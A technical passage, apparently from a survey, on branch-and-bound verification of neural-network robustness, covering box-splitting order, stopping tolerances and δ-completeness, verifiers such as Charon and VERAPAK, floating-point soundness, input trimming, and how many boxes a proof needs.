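| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 |

On false claims that both programs solved, the greedy version had a median speed-up of about 2.5 on the Base network and about 3 on the Deep network. On true claims, both versions took about as long as the baseline, as expected from the order-independence argument. The greedy version solved 271 problems that the baseline did not, and the same argument implies that nearly all of these were false claims.

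Over all problems, the greedy version's median speed-up was 2.21 and its maximum was 81. The minimum was 0.02, so on one problem it was about 50 times slower than the baseline, probably because the baseline found a counterexample early by luck.

The gain may be smaller in verifiers that begin with a strong attack. The baseline looked for counterexamples only by testing the input that the relaxation returned for each subproblem. A gradient-based attack on the whole region might have refuted many of the same claims before any splitting.

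### When the aim is the tightest bound

Some applications need an accurate bound, not just its sign. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) describes a simulated vehicle that avoids colliding with another vehicle without knowing its exact position. A network scores 11 possible actions, and the vehicle takes the one with the highest certified lower bound on its score. Loose bounds made the vehicle too cautious, and it took 9 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 7 seconds when splitting tightened the bounds.

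The certified lower bound for a region is the lowest of its boxes' bounds, so the worst box alone determines it. Suppose three boxes have bounds of −0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. The region's bound is −0.4, and splitting either of the other two boxes cannot change it. If the verifier splits the worst box and its halves have bounds of −0.2 and 0.1, the region's bound rises to −0.2.

If the cuts are fixed, always splitting the worst box is the best order. To reach a bound of at least t, any method has to split every box it encounters whose bound is below t. Until the verifier reaches t, the worst box's bound is below t, so splitting that box is never unnecessary. Benadé and Hooker prove this for optimisation problems with a finite number of possible solutions. They show that splitting all the subproblems tied for the worst bound gives the smallest tree for a given bound and the tightest bound for a given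 tree size.

The same reasoning explains why robustness proofs do not need a special order. The target, zero, is known in advance, and the verifier discards every box whose bound is above it, so it makes no unnecessary splits whatever the order. When the aim is the tightest bound achievable in a given time, no target is known in advance, and a poor order can waste splits on boxes that do not affect the answer.

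In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020) use simulations to avoid some of this waste. They want a small box that contains all of a network's possible outputs. They first run the network on sample inputs and draw the smallest box around the results. If the outputs computed for an input box all lie inside this sampled box, splitting the input box further cannot make the final answer smaller, so the program sets it aside. It bisects the other input boxes until they reach a minimum width.

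Using 1,000 simulations, this simulation-guided method needed 397 boxes and 0.14 seconds to find the output range of a network that predicts a robot arm's position from two joint angles. A uniform grid needed 16,384 boxes and 4.43 seconds to find the same range. The specification-guided algorithm had needed only 15 boxes for the arm, because the safe limits it checked were wider than the actual range and the proof could use much looser bounds.

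The simulation-guided method determines which boxes may need more work, but not which to split first. Everett and colleagues describe one version that takes the newest box from a stack and a greedy version that takes the box whose computed outputs extend furthest beyond the sampled range. For the lower bound of a single output, the greedy version takes the worst box, which is the one with the lowest computed bound.

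Everett and colleagues also tested an adaptive version. It starts from an input whose output is near the middle of the sampled range and expands a box around it while the computed outputs stay within that range. It never has to split this box and applies the greedy method to the rest of the region.

They compared these methods on a random network with two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and two outputs. Each method had 2 seconds to enclose the possible outputs in a convex shape. The error is the extra area of this shape as a fraction of the true area. The greedy version used 280 boxes and the adaptive version 275, and both had an error of 0.018. This was at least 79% lower than the error of the simulation-guided method with the same linear relaxation, and 95% lower than that of the original method, which used interval arithmetic.

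For a robot arm, the adaptive version with linear relaxation had 96% less error than the original method after 2 seconds. Changing the method of choosing boxes but keeping interval arithmetic reduced the error by 80%. The better bounds from linear relaxation then reduced the remaining error by a factor of five. The methods of choosing boxes differed in more than their order, because the greedy and adaptive versions measured distance from the convex shape, while the original method was designed for a rectangular range.

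The greedy version did not always have the lowest error. Everett and colleagues also tested ten random networks with two inputs, 100 hidden neurons and two outputs, and allowed each method up to 100 bound computations. The table gives the average errors. Fast-Lin and CROWN are two forms of linear relaxation.

| What the method bounds | Type of bound | Simulation-guided | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
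| Lower limits of the outputs | Interval arithmetic | 0.247 | 0.170 |
| Lower limits of the outputs | Fast-Lin | 0.00170 | 0.00394 |
| Lower limits of the outputs | CROWN | 0.00134 | 0.00349 |
| Rectangular output range | Interval arithmetic | 4.06 | 3.44 |
| Rectangular output range | Fast-Lin | 0.0170 | 0.0548 |
| Rectangular output range | CROWN | 0.0123 | 0.0532 |
| Convex output shape | Interval arithmetic | 1.49 | 1.44 |
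| Convex output shape | Fast-Lin | 0.112 | 0.0723 |
| Convex output shape | CROWN | 0.109 | 0.0665 |

With linear relaxation, the greedy version's errors were 2.3 to 4.3 times as large when finding lower limits and rectangular ranges. Of these tasks, finding lower limits is the closest to verification. On deeper networks and networks with four inputs, the greedy version had the smaller error in every comparison. For example, on the deeper networks it reduced the error of the lower limits with CROWN from 0.000161 to 0.000054.

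Everett and colleagues do not explain the losses. The losses do not contradict Benadé and Hooker's result, which concerns a single number and assumes that splitting never makes a bound worse. These networks have two outputs, and the worst box for one may not be the worst for the other. Linear relaxation can also give half of a box a looser bound than the whole box if a simple rule chooses the slopes.

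### Why Dörfler marking does not fit

Dörfler marking selects cells that account for a share θ of the sum of the squared error indicators. This suits finite elements because every cell adds to the estimated total error. In verification, the bound for a region is the lowest bound among its boxes, so the other boxes don't add to it.

Suppose four boxes have bounds of −0.5, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, and the verifier uses the squares of these bounds as indicators. The squares add up to 0.73, so Dörfler marking with θ = 0.5 selects the worst box and one of the others. Splitting the worst box can raise the region's bound to −0.4, but splitting the second box as well cannot raise it further, because the remaining two still have bounds of −0.4. To prove robustness, the verifier has to split all four boxes anyway. If the claim is false, it needs only one box that contains a counterexample, however large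 the other indicators are.

The maximum strategy, which marks every cell whose indicator is close to the largest, suits the search for tight bounds better. A verifier could use it to fill a graphics processor with the boxes whose bounds are close to the worst. Dörfler marking is better for goals where the boxes' contributions add up, such as reducing the volume not yet proved safe.

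## When to stop: one-sided bounds and tolerances

An adaptive mesh program stops when its estimated error falls below a tolerance the user chose, whereas a verifier stops working on a box when it has determined the sign of the smallest margin there, even if its bound on that margin is very inaccurate.

The certified lower bound L(B) equals the smallest margin μ on box B minus the bound error, so the box passes exactly when the error is smaller than μ. The required accuracy therefore depends on μ, which varies from box to box and is not known in advance.

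In the two-input example network, the first linear bound gave L(B) = −0.25, while the true minimum was 0.25, so the bound error was 0.5. Raising the network's constant from 3.25 to 4 raises the minimum to 1 and L(B) to 0.5 but leaves the bound error unchanged. The box now passes without splitting because L(B) is positive, but a program that refined until the bound error was below 0.1 would still split it. The same tolerance would be too loose for a network whose smallest margin is 0.05, because L(B) could still be negative. Any fixed positive tolerance has this problem, because some robust network has a smaller margin.

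### What each sign proves

L(B) is a one-sided bound. A positive L(B) proves that the box is safe, but a zero or negative one proves nothing, because only an actual counterexample can refute the claim. The lowest margin U that a search has found is one-sided in the opposite direction. If U ≤ 0, the search has found a counterexample, but U > 0 does not prove that the box is safe. A box remains undecided while L(B) ≤ 0 < U.

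*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the usual names for the two guarantees a verifier can offer. A verifier is sound if every claim it verifies is true, and complete if it verifies every true claim. Soundness follows from the one-sided bound, but completeness also requires the loop to finish.

If the bounds become exact as boxes shrink, and the verifier eventually splits every failed box, the loop finishes whenever μ is not zero. If μ is positive, all sufficiently small boxes pass. If μ is negative, the margin is negative at all inputs close enough to the one where it equals μ, because the network is continuous. Some box eventually contains only such inputs, so any input the search tests in that box is a counterexample.

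### When the smallest margin is exactly zero

Let

m(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x), with x between 0 and 1.

This is the distance between 3x and 1, so the margin is zero at x = 1/3 and positive everywhere else. The claim that m is always positive therefore has exactly one counterexample. Repeated bisection leaves exactly one box that contains 1/3, and every other box passes. On the remaining box, the best linear relaxation gives L(B) = 0, which is the true minimum. A mesh program would stop here for any tolerance, because the error is zero. The verifier keeps splitting forever unless its search tests x = 1/3, which no binary fraction equals.

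Splitting on a neuron solves this example. When the first neuron is on, x is at least 1/3 and the margin is 3x − 1, so a linear program finds the minimum of zero exactly. Such exact methods are not always available for other functions. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) point out in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* that no algorithm can decide every case once a formula may contain the sine function.

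Some claims concern a quantity whose minimum is zero by design. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to prove that a neural controller steers a system towards an equilibrium. The proof needs a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every path. The function cannot decrease at the equilibrium, so a requirement that it strictly decrease fails there, however good the controller is.

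Li and colleagues deal with this in two ways. In one example, their code lets the inequality fail by up to one millionth. For systems that evolve in continuous time, they exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the claim. The proof then shows that every path from the certified region enters this neighbourhood and stays there, but not that the path converges to the equilibrium.

### A tolerance for one of the two answers

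Gao and colleagues proposed a general solution, which they call δ-completeness. Applied to a margin, it requires the solver to give one of two answers for a chosen δ > 0:

- Safe: m(x) > 0 for every x in the region.
- δ-unsafe: m(x) ≤ δ for some x in the region.

If μ is positive but no larger than δ, either answer is correct. The solver therefore never has to distinguish zero from a tiny positive number, the requirement that made the exact problem impossible.

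To prove that such solvers exist, Gao and colleagues use a grid of inputs fine enough that the margin at any input differs by less than δ/4 from the margin at some grid point. The solver computes the margin at each grid point with an error below δ/8. For a single margin, a threshold of δ/2 is then enough. If every computed value is above δ/2, the true margin is above δ/2 − δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 everywhere, and the region is safe. Otherwise, some grid point has a true margin of at most 5δ/8, so the region is δ-unsafe.

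The tolerance weakens only the second answer. "Safe" still means that every margin is positive. In a mesh program, by contrast, the tolerance applies to the successful result, which may be wrong by up to that amount. Gao and colleagues defend the weaker answer by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe if a tiny perturbation would make it unsafe.

This defence works better for physical systems than for classifiers, whose scores have no natural scale. Multiplying the weights and biases in a classifier's final layer by 1,000 doesn't change its classifications, but it makes every margin 1,000 times larger. A value of δ therefore means little unless the user compares it with the network's typical margins.

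### Charon

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a δ-complete verifier. Charon runs the usual branch-and-bound loop, except that it searches each box by projected gradient descent before trying to prove the box safe. If the search finds an input x* with a margin of at most δ, Charon returns x* and stops.

With a threshold of zero instead of δ, Charon might never finish, because gradient descent can miss the minimum even in a tiny box. The termination proof for δ > 0 assumes that every cut shrinks the box's diameter, the greatest distance between two of its points, by at least a fixed factor. It also assumes that the computed set of possible outputs has a diameter at most K times that of the box, for some constant K.

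After enough cuts, the output set of every remaining box has a diameter below δ/2. If the margin at x* is at most δ, Charon stops. If it is more than δ, every score in the output set differs from its value at x* by less than δ/2. The margin is the difference between two scores, so it falls by less than δ and stays positive throughout the box, and the box passes. The argument works for any x* in the box, so it does not depend on how good the search is. In the example with a zero at 1/3, a threshold of δ = 0.01 stops the program after at most eight bisections, because every input in the remaining box then has a margin below 0.01.

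The first assumption is harder to satisfy than Anderson and colleagues suggest. They write that any rule for choosing cuts can meet it by keeping the cut away from the box's boundary, but the rule must also cut long sides often enough, because halving the short side of a long, thin box hardly changes its diameter. Otherwise, smart branching is not guaranteed to finish.

Charon learns its rule from examples. It describes each box by four numbers: the distance from the centre to x*, the margin at x*, the size of the gradient there, and the average length of the sides. A matrix of learned weights uses these numbers to determine whether to cut the longest side or the side with the most influence on the correct answer's score, and where to cut between the centre and x*. It also determines whether to compute the outputs with intervals or with zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes that track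 dependences between neurons.

Anderson and colleagues trained the weights on 12 ACAS Xu properties and then tested Charon on image classifiers. In each problem, the brighter pixels of an image could become even brighter. On 585 problems with fully connected networks, each limited to 1,000 seconds of processor time, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

Part of this advantage came from the search for counterexamples. Charon refuted 123 claims, Reluplex refuted one and ReluVal refuted none. Among true claims, ReluVal solved 35% to 70% as many as Charon. Anderson and colleagues credit the learned rule for this difference, but ReluVal also uses a different kind of bound, so the comparison does not isolate the rule's effect.

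### Termination without a verdict

Some verifiers continue after the first counterexample to sort the whole region into safe and unsafe parts. The margin is zero along the boundary between these parts, so a box that crosses the boundary is neither entirely safe nor entirely unsafe. A program that keeps splitting every unresolved box would therefore never finish.

VERAPAK is a verifier of this kind, and users can plug in different methods for bounding and attacking its boxes. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, proved that its splitting must end even if those methods never resolve a single box. Their argument relies on the finite precision of computer arithmetic. Dividing a side of width W into d equal parts, k times over, leaves pieces of width W/dᵏ. They take 2⁻¹⁴⁹ as the smallest distance the computer can represent, so each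 side allows at most

K = log_d(W / 2⁻¹⁴⁹)

divisions, rounded up. With N inputs, no box can have more than N·K divisions behind it.

Charon's proof guarantees an answer if the bounds improve as boxes shrink. VERAPAK's proof does not assume this, but some tiny boxes may remain unresolved when splitting ends. Its limit on splitting is also far too large to matter in practice. With five inputs of width 1 and repeated halving, it allows 745 levels and up to about 10²²⁴ boxes.

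More important for correctness, Davis and colleagues also proved that the pieces of a box cover it completely and do not overlap. If the program lost a piece, it could declare a region safe without examining all of it. They checked these proofs by computer, using a model of the algorithm in the verification language Dafny.

The model uses exact real numbers, but VERAPAK is a Python program that rounds. Davis and colleagues therefore also ran the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations. Their tests allowed a relative error of 10⁻⁴ to avoid false alarms from rounding, so a very thin gap between two pieces could have gone unnoticed.

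### Guidance and proof

A robustness proof depends only on valid bounds and on boxes that leave no gaps. The scores that choose which side to cut, the order of the boxes and any estimate of the bound error affect only how long the proof takes. Charon can therefore use a learned rule with no guarantee. If the rule is bad, the verifier may run out of time and return no answer, but it cannot return a false proof.

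A mesh program also uses the error estimate to determine when to stop. It stops once the estimate is below a tolerance, so an estimate that is too low can end the run with an inaccurate solution. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, the estimate is 0.008, and the true error can be up to three times the estimate. The program stops, although the error may be as large as 0.024.

Mesh estimators with guaranteed constants, such as the one for the loaded string, avoid this risk. They are one-sided in the same way as L(B), since a value below the tolerance proves that the solution is accurate enough, but a value above it leaves open whether it is. They can also be just as wasteful. On the string with the rapidly alternating load, the program would continue refining the mesh long after the solution was accurate enough.

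Most verifiers compute their bounds with rounded numbers, so their results are less certain than the mathematics suggests. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that ignoring rounding can make a verifier's proofs wrong. They found adversarial inputs for networks that a complete verifier had certified as robust, and constructed networks for which another verifier gave false results.

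Rounding can change the sign of a margin, as in the example with a zero at 1/3. The closest double-precision number to 1/3 is slightly too small, and the true margin there is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷. When the computer multiplies this number by 3, it rounds the result to exactly 1, so it computes a margin of zero and reports a counterexample even though the true margin is positive. A similar error in L(B) could make a negative bound look positive.

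*No Soundness in the Real World* explains that the result can also depend on the order of operations. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders may compute slightly different scores for the same network, so a proof about one may not hold for the other.

If the verifier has a proven limit ε on the rounding error in L(B), it can require L(B) > ε instead of L(B) > 0. This makes the proof sound again, but robust boxes with a smallest margin of ε or less may never pass. Another precaution is to check the proof separately. *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) describes dReal, a δ-complete solver that writes out a logical proof of its answer for a theorem prover to check. Davis and colleagues mention a formally verified checker for proofs from Marabou. With such a checker, users don't have to trust the much larger program that found the proof.

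### Discarding part of a box

The linear bound m(x) ≥ a·x + b holds at every input in the box separately, so Zhou and colleagues can trim away the part of a failed box where a·x + b is positive. A mesh program usually cannot drop part of its domain this way, because the solution in one place depends on the solution elsewhere.

In the two-input example, the linear bound on the whole box is 3 + 3x₂ − 0.25x₁. It is positive wherever x₂ exceeds −11/12, so a single step leaves a thin slab with 1/24 of the original area. The slab is no easier to prove than the whole box, because the neurons depend only on x₁, whose range has not changed. But the bound also limits x₁, because even at x₂ = −1, where the bound is lowest, it is positive for every negative x₁. The remaining box has x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and −11/12, which is 1/48 of the original area.

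On this smaller box, neuron 1 is always on, and recomputing the linear relaxation gives a bound of 0.75. This completes the proof after two bounds and no splits, whereas smart branching needed five splits. The true minimum of 0.25 was in the part the verifier discarded, but the verifier didn't have to find it because the first linear bound already showed that the margin was positive there.

There is a simple formula for how much to keep. If L(B) is negative, the linear bound has to rise by |L(B)| from its lowest point to reach zero. Moving along input i raises it at a rate of |aᵢ|, so the verifier needs to keep only the part of that side within

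|L(B)| / |aᵢ|

of the end where the linear bound is lowest. If this distance is longer than the side, the verifier keeps the whole side. Otherwise, the fraction it keeps is |L(B)| divided by the smart-branching score |aᵢ|wᵢ, where wᵢ is the length of the side. Trimming therefore achieves in one step what smart branching does with repeated cuts of a side that has a large linear effect. The formula is equivalent to one that Zhou and colleagues derive for Clip-and-Verify, and they prove that no smaller box contains all the inputs that remain to be checked.

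Trimming doesn't always help. When the network's constant is 3.1, the best linear bound is 2.975 + 3x₂, which narrows x₂ to an interval 1/120 wide but does not limit x₁ at all. The neurons' limits and the failing bound stay the same. Another round of trimming removes nothing, so the verifier still has to cut x₁.

In *Out of the Shadows*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025) trim input sets using zonotopes. They write every input as a combination of factors between −1 and 1. The computed outputs depend on the same factors, plus new ones for the approximation errors, so a condition for unsafe outputs becomes a condition on the input's factors. In one of their examples, an output is unsafe only if it is at least 1.5, and the computed output is 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂. An unsafe input must then have β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, so β₁ cannot be negative and β₂ cannot be positive, which leaves a quarter of the original set.

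Koller and colleagues prove that the smaller set contains a counterexample exactly when the original set does. Their program can therefore compute new outputs for the smaller set and trim again. In their tests on two ACAS Xu properties, adding trimming to the same program reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,073 to 406 on property 1, and from 24,786 to 1,024 on property 3. They got the 1,024 figure by applying the condition layer by layer. Transferring it from the outputs to the inputs in a single step left 1,983 subproblems.

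Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of their method in α,β-CROWN. The simpler one only trims the box, while the full one also uses the slanted boundary a·x + b = 0 to tighten the limits of individual neurons. This means minimising a linear function over a box with one extra linear constraint, which requires little more than sorting the inputs by a ratio of coefficients. If there are several constraints, they handle them one at a time. In their comparison, a general-purpose solver took over 880 times as long per round, even when limited to ten iterations.

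The table shows the number of boxes on three competition benchmarks, and the total time for each version of the method.

| Benchmark | Boxes, no trimming | Boxes, trimming only | Boxes, full method | Time (s), trimming only | Time (s), full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 3,124,100 | 1,533,068 | 151 | 169 |
| lsnc (stability of controllers) | 142,293,985 | 92,402,227 | 5,334,421 | 99 | 84 |
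| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,691,750 | 2,141,288 | 1,194 | 2,846 |

The full method always needed the fewest boxes, but it was faster only on lsnc, where it eliminated 96% of them. On nn4sys, it used 20% fewer boxes than trimming alone but took more than twice as long. Splitting each box before trimming, then trimming each half with the parent's linear bound, reduced the number of boxes on ACAS Xu from 3,124,100 to 2,557,715 in about the same time.

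The method made the biggest difference on harder control problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove within three days that a neural controller stabilises a simulated quadrotor. Without trimming, α,β-CROWN ran out of time. With trimming alone, the proof took 58 hours and 2.6 billion boxes, and with the full method it took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. With a larger region of starting states, only the full method finished, after 29 hours.

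## How many boxes a proof needs

A box passes only when the error in its bound is smaller than its smallest margin, so a proof needs small boxes where the margin is small and can use large ones elsewhere. The margin therefore largely determines the number of boxes. The optimal-rate theorems for adaptive meshes relate the number of cells to the error in a similar way.

### A count from a slope bound

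The easiest bound to analyse uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that changing every input by at most r changes the margin by at most K·r. On a cube with centre c and half-width r, this gives

L(B) = m(c) − K·r.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022) built a verifier, *ReachLipBnB*, on a bound of this type. It computes a Lipschitz constant once, by solving an optimisation problem, and can then bound the network's output over any box by evaluating the network at the box's centre. It uses straight-line distance, so half the box's diagonal replaces r.

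The cube passes once r is below m(c)/K. With d inputs, a cube near x can therefore have a width of about 2m(x)/K and a volume of about (2m(x)/K)^d. Dividing each small piece of the region by this volume and adding up the results gives an estimate of the number of boxes:

N ≈ (K/2)^d ∫ dx / m(x)^d.

Upper and lower limits on N follow from the same reasoning. If the verifier halves every side of each failed cube, a final cube of half-width r comes from a failed parent of half-width 2r. The margin at the parent's centre was at most 2Kr, so it is at most 4Kr anywhere in the parent. The final cube has volume (2r)^d, so it adds at least 1/(2K)^d to the integral. The final cubes do not overlap, so their number is at most (2K)^d times the integral.

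For the lower limit, suppose the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is K′, which is less than K. Throughout a cube that has passed, the margin is more than (1 − K′/K)·m(c), so the cube adds at most (2/(K − K′))^d to the integral. Together, the two limits are

((K − K′)/2)^d ∫ dx / m(x)^d ≤ N ≤ (2K)^d ∫ dx / m(x)^d.

For example, let the margin be 0.5 everywhere on the unit cube, with K = 10. The boxes must be slightly narrower than 0.1, so the proof needs about 10^d of them, which is 100 with two inputs and 100,000 with five. Repeated halving produces boxes of width 1/8, which are too wide, and then 1/16, so it needs 256 boxes with two inputs and 1,048,576 with five.

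A small margin requires many boxes only if it extends over a large part of the region. The table compares two margins on the interval from −1 to 1. One is 0.01 everywhere. The other is 0.01 + 10|x|, which falls to 0.01 only at x = 0.

| Margin | K | K times the integral | Final boxes with repeated halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 10 | 2,000 | 1,024 |
| V-shaped | 10 | 14 | 2 |
| Flat | 20 | 4,000 | 2,048 |
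| V-shaped | 20 | 28 | 20 |

The V-shaped margin needs only two boxes with K = 10 because its slope is exactly 10 on both sides, which makes the bound exact on each half. A verifier rarely has an exact value for the steepest slope, so K = 20 is more realistic.

### The matching theorem from optimisation

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) proved a similar result for optimisation in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*. They consider algorithms that search for the maximum of a function using only its values at points the algorithm chooses. The algorithm is given a Lipschitz constant in advance. It must return its best point and a certificate, which is a number that provably bounds how far the value at that point is from the true maximum.

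Searching for the smallest margin μ is the same problem upside down. In these terms, the theorem says that the number of evaluations needed to certify μ to within ε is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (m(x) − μ + ε)^d.

The upper bound is a constant times the integral, and it comes from an algorithm that always splits the most promising cell, which for a verifier is the box with the lowest bound. The lower bound applies to every certified algorithm and is also a constant times the integral, but it is weaker by a factor of about log(1/ε). The constants depend on K and d, and the one in the lower bound contains the factor (1 − K′/K)^d. An upper bound of this form had been known for one input since 1991, but extending it to more inputs had remained an open problem.

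The lower bound holds for each function separately. Bachoc and colleagues point out that even an algorithm designed with full knowledge of the function could not do better. Its certificate must be valid for every function with the same Lipschitz constant and the same values at the tested points.

The theorem assumes that K is strictly larger than K′. If the two are equal, a proof can be much shorter than the integral suggests. One of their examples is a function on a ball that rises from the centre in every direction at the steepest slope allowed. With d ≥ 2 inputs, two evaluations are enough to find and certify its maximum, although the integral grows at least as fast as 1/ε^(d−1).

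A robustness proof differs from this problem because it compares the margin with zero instead of with the unknown minimum. If ε = μ, the integral becomes the one in the box count, so certifying the smallest margin to within its own size takes about as much work as proving it positive, and certifying it more accurately takes more. For example, suppose the margin is 6 everywhere on the unit square and K = 10. A single box covering the square gives a lower bound of 1, which proves the margin positive, but certifying that the minimum is at least 5.99 takes about 250,000 boxes.

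### Why a constant margin can be expensive

A mesh program represents a constant exactly with one cell. A verifier that only evaluates the network cannot cover a constant margin with one box, because it can't rule out a dip to zero between the points it has tested. In the example with a margin of 0.5 and K = 10, such a dip could be only 0.05 away from a tested point, so the verifier has to test points closely enough to exclude one everywhere.

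Besides sample values, a finite element program has the equation, and it uses the load f over the whole cell to compute the residual. Similarly, a verifier has the network's weights, which linear relaxation uses. This relaxation loses precision only at neurons that can switch, so if the margin is constant and no neuron switches, one box is enough for any number of inputs.

However, a constant margin does not guarantee that no neuron switches. Let every input lie between −1 and 1, and let

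m(x) = 0.5 + 5 · sum over inputs of (ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) − xᵢ).

Each term in the sum is zero, so the margin is always 0.5. But a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately loses 2.5 for every input whose range includes both signs. It therefore has to cut every input at zero, which produces 2^d boxes, or 4 with two inputs and 32 with five. A verifier that uses only a Lipschitz constant and allows each ReLU any slope between 0 and 1 gets K = 5d, and needs about 400 boxes with two inputs and 312 million with five. Linear relaxation needs far fewer boxes here, but the number still grows exponentially with d.

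If the verifier relaxed the two neurons for each input together, it could verify the whole region as one box, because the difference between the two neurons is always xᵢ. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations can give exact bounds with fewer pieces than single-neuron ones, but that no such relaxation is exact for every network. In one of its examples, a two-input network has a minimum of 1, but even the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately gives a lower bound of at most 0. Such networks still require splitting or some other refinement.

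### Convergence order and the cluster problem

The box count also depends on how quickly the bounds improve as boxes shrink. A bound has convergence order p if, for some constant C, the bound error on every box of width w is at most

C·w^p.

The Lipschitz bound and interval arithmetic both have order 1. If the margin is smooth, the verifier can get a bound of order 2 by taking the tangent plane at the centre of the box and subtracting the most that curvature could lower the margin below that plane within the box. This method requires a limit on the network's second derivatives, so it suits smooth activation functions better than ReLU. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes a branch-and-bound method based on such limits.

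With order p, a box near x passes once C·w^p is below m(x), so the number of boxes is roughly

C^(d/p) ∫ dx / m(x)^(d/p).

Going from order 1 to order 2 halves the exponent of the margin in the integral. The difference is greatest near a smooth minimum, where the margin is almost flat. Branch-and-bound programs often process very many small boxes around such a minimum. This is called the cluster problem, and Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, credit Du and Kearfott with the first analysis of it.

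As the minimum margin μ shrinks, a proof needs more first-order boxes because their width must shrink faster than the neighbourhood they fill. Suppose the margin near its minimum is μ + ½λt², where t is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The margin stays below 2μ out to a distance of √(2μ/λ). First-order boxes there must have a width of about μ/K, so the number needed to fill this neighbourhood is proportional to μ^(−d/2), where d is the number of inputs. If μ is 100 times smaller, the proof needs 100 times as many boxes there with two inputs and 100,000 times as many with five. Second-order boxes have a width of about √(μ/C), which shrinks at the same rate as the neighbourhood, so their number does not depend on μ.

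Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, obtained the same powers for optimisation, with the required accuracy ε in place of μ. In verification, the cluster problem therefore mainly affects claims that are only just true. Dym (2020), in *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization*, describes its effect on total work, which typically grows like a power of 1/ε with first-order bounds and like log(1/ε) with second-order bounds.

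Second-order bounds can still require many boxes if C is large. Wechsung and colleagues compare C with λ, which here means the smallest curvature in any direction at the minimum. If C is at most λ/8, one box covers the neighbourhood for any number of inputs. If C is at most λ/4, 1 + 2d boxes are enough, which is 11 with five inputs. For C = 4λ, their formula gives 3,584 boxes with five inputs, and the number grows exponentially with d. These figures assume that the minimum is at the centre of a box. If it lies at a corner where boxes meet, 2^d boxes contain it.

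A ReLU network's margin is piecewise linear, so its minimum may lie at a kink, as in the V-shaped example, but not in a smooth bowl. Kannan and Barton note that first-order bounds can be sufficient at a kink. If the margin rises from μ at a rate of at least s in every direction, the integral grows only like log(1/μ), although the number of boxes can still contain a factor of (K/s)^d. A Lipschitz bound does worst when the margin stays at μ over a whole region, which takes about (K/μ)^d boxes for a region of fixed size.

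For smooth functions, Dym found a way to get order 2 from a single evaluation per box. If the minimum is not on the edge of the region, the slope at the minimum is zero. In the cube that contains the minimum, the value at the centre therefore exceeds it by at most ½Mρ², where M limits the curvature and ρ is half the cube's diagonal. So if the margin at the centre, m(c), is greater than ½Mρ² in every cube, the minimum margin must be positive. For this proof, m(c) − ½Mρ² has to be a valid lower bound only on the cube that contains the minimum, and it may not be one on some of the others.

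### The cost of dimension

Most meshes divide physical space, which has two or three dimensions, or four if the mesh also covers time. A uniform mesh with 100 cells in each direction has a million cells in three dimensions, which an ordinary computer can handle. Cutting each of the 784 inputs of an MNIST classifier just once gives about 10²³⁶ boxes, and no rule for choosing boxes can keep the number manageable if most inputs need a cut.

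The number of inputs, d, is an exponent in the box count, so improving the bound also helps more as d grows. Halving K divides the estimate by 4 with two inputs and by 32 with five.

Vanaret, Gotteland and colleagues (2014), in *Certified Global Minima for a Benchmark of Difficult Optimization Problems*, measured an effect of this kind. Their program combines interval branch and bound with an evolutionary search for good points. They used it to minimise two mathematically equivalent formulas for Rana's function, a standard test function with many local minima. The second formula gives tighter interval bounds. The table shows how many seconds it took to certify the minimum with each formula.

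| Formula | 2 variables | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables | 6 variables | 7 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 6.5 | 254 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Second | 0.009 | 0.12 | 1.45 | 18.5 | 244 | 3,300 |

Each extra variable multiplied the running time by 26 to 39 with the first formula and by 12 to 14 with the second. The second formula's tighter bounds made the program 175 times faster with four variables, but the time still grew exponentially with the number of variables.

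However, the number of variables does not always determine how many boxes a proof needs. Vanaret and colleagues certified the minimum of another test function, Michalewicz's, with 75 variables. Its variables do not interact, because the function is a sum of terms that each depend on only one variable. The inputs of an image classifier usually interact, because each neuron combines many pixels.

### What the hardness results exclude

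These counts apply to particular methods, and a cleverer verifier might avoid the exponential growth. Katz and colleagues proved that verification is NP-complete, but their proof allows the number of inputs to grow with the problem. It therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes, for example, 2^d·N³ steps, where d is the number of inputs and N is the length of the network's description. Such an algorithm would be practical for very large networks with only a few inputs.

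Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, ruled this out under a standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time in the number of variables. If it is true, no algorithm can verify every ReLU network in time ρ(d)·N^q with a fixed power q, no matter how fast ρ grows. The power of N has to grow in proportion to d, even for networks with one hidden layer.

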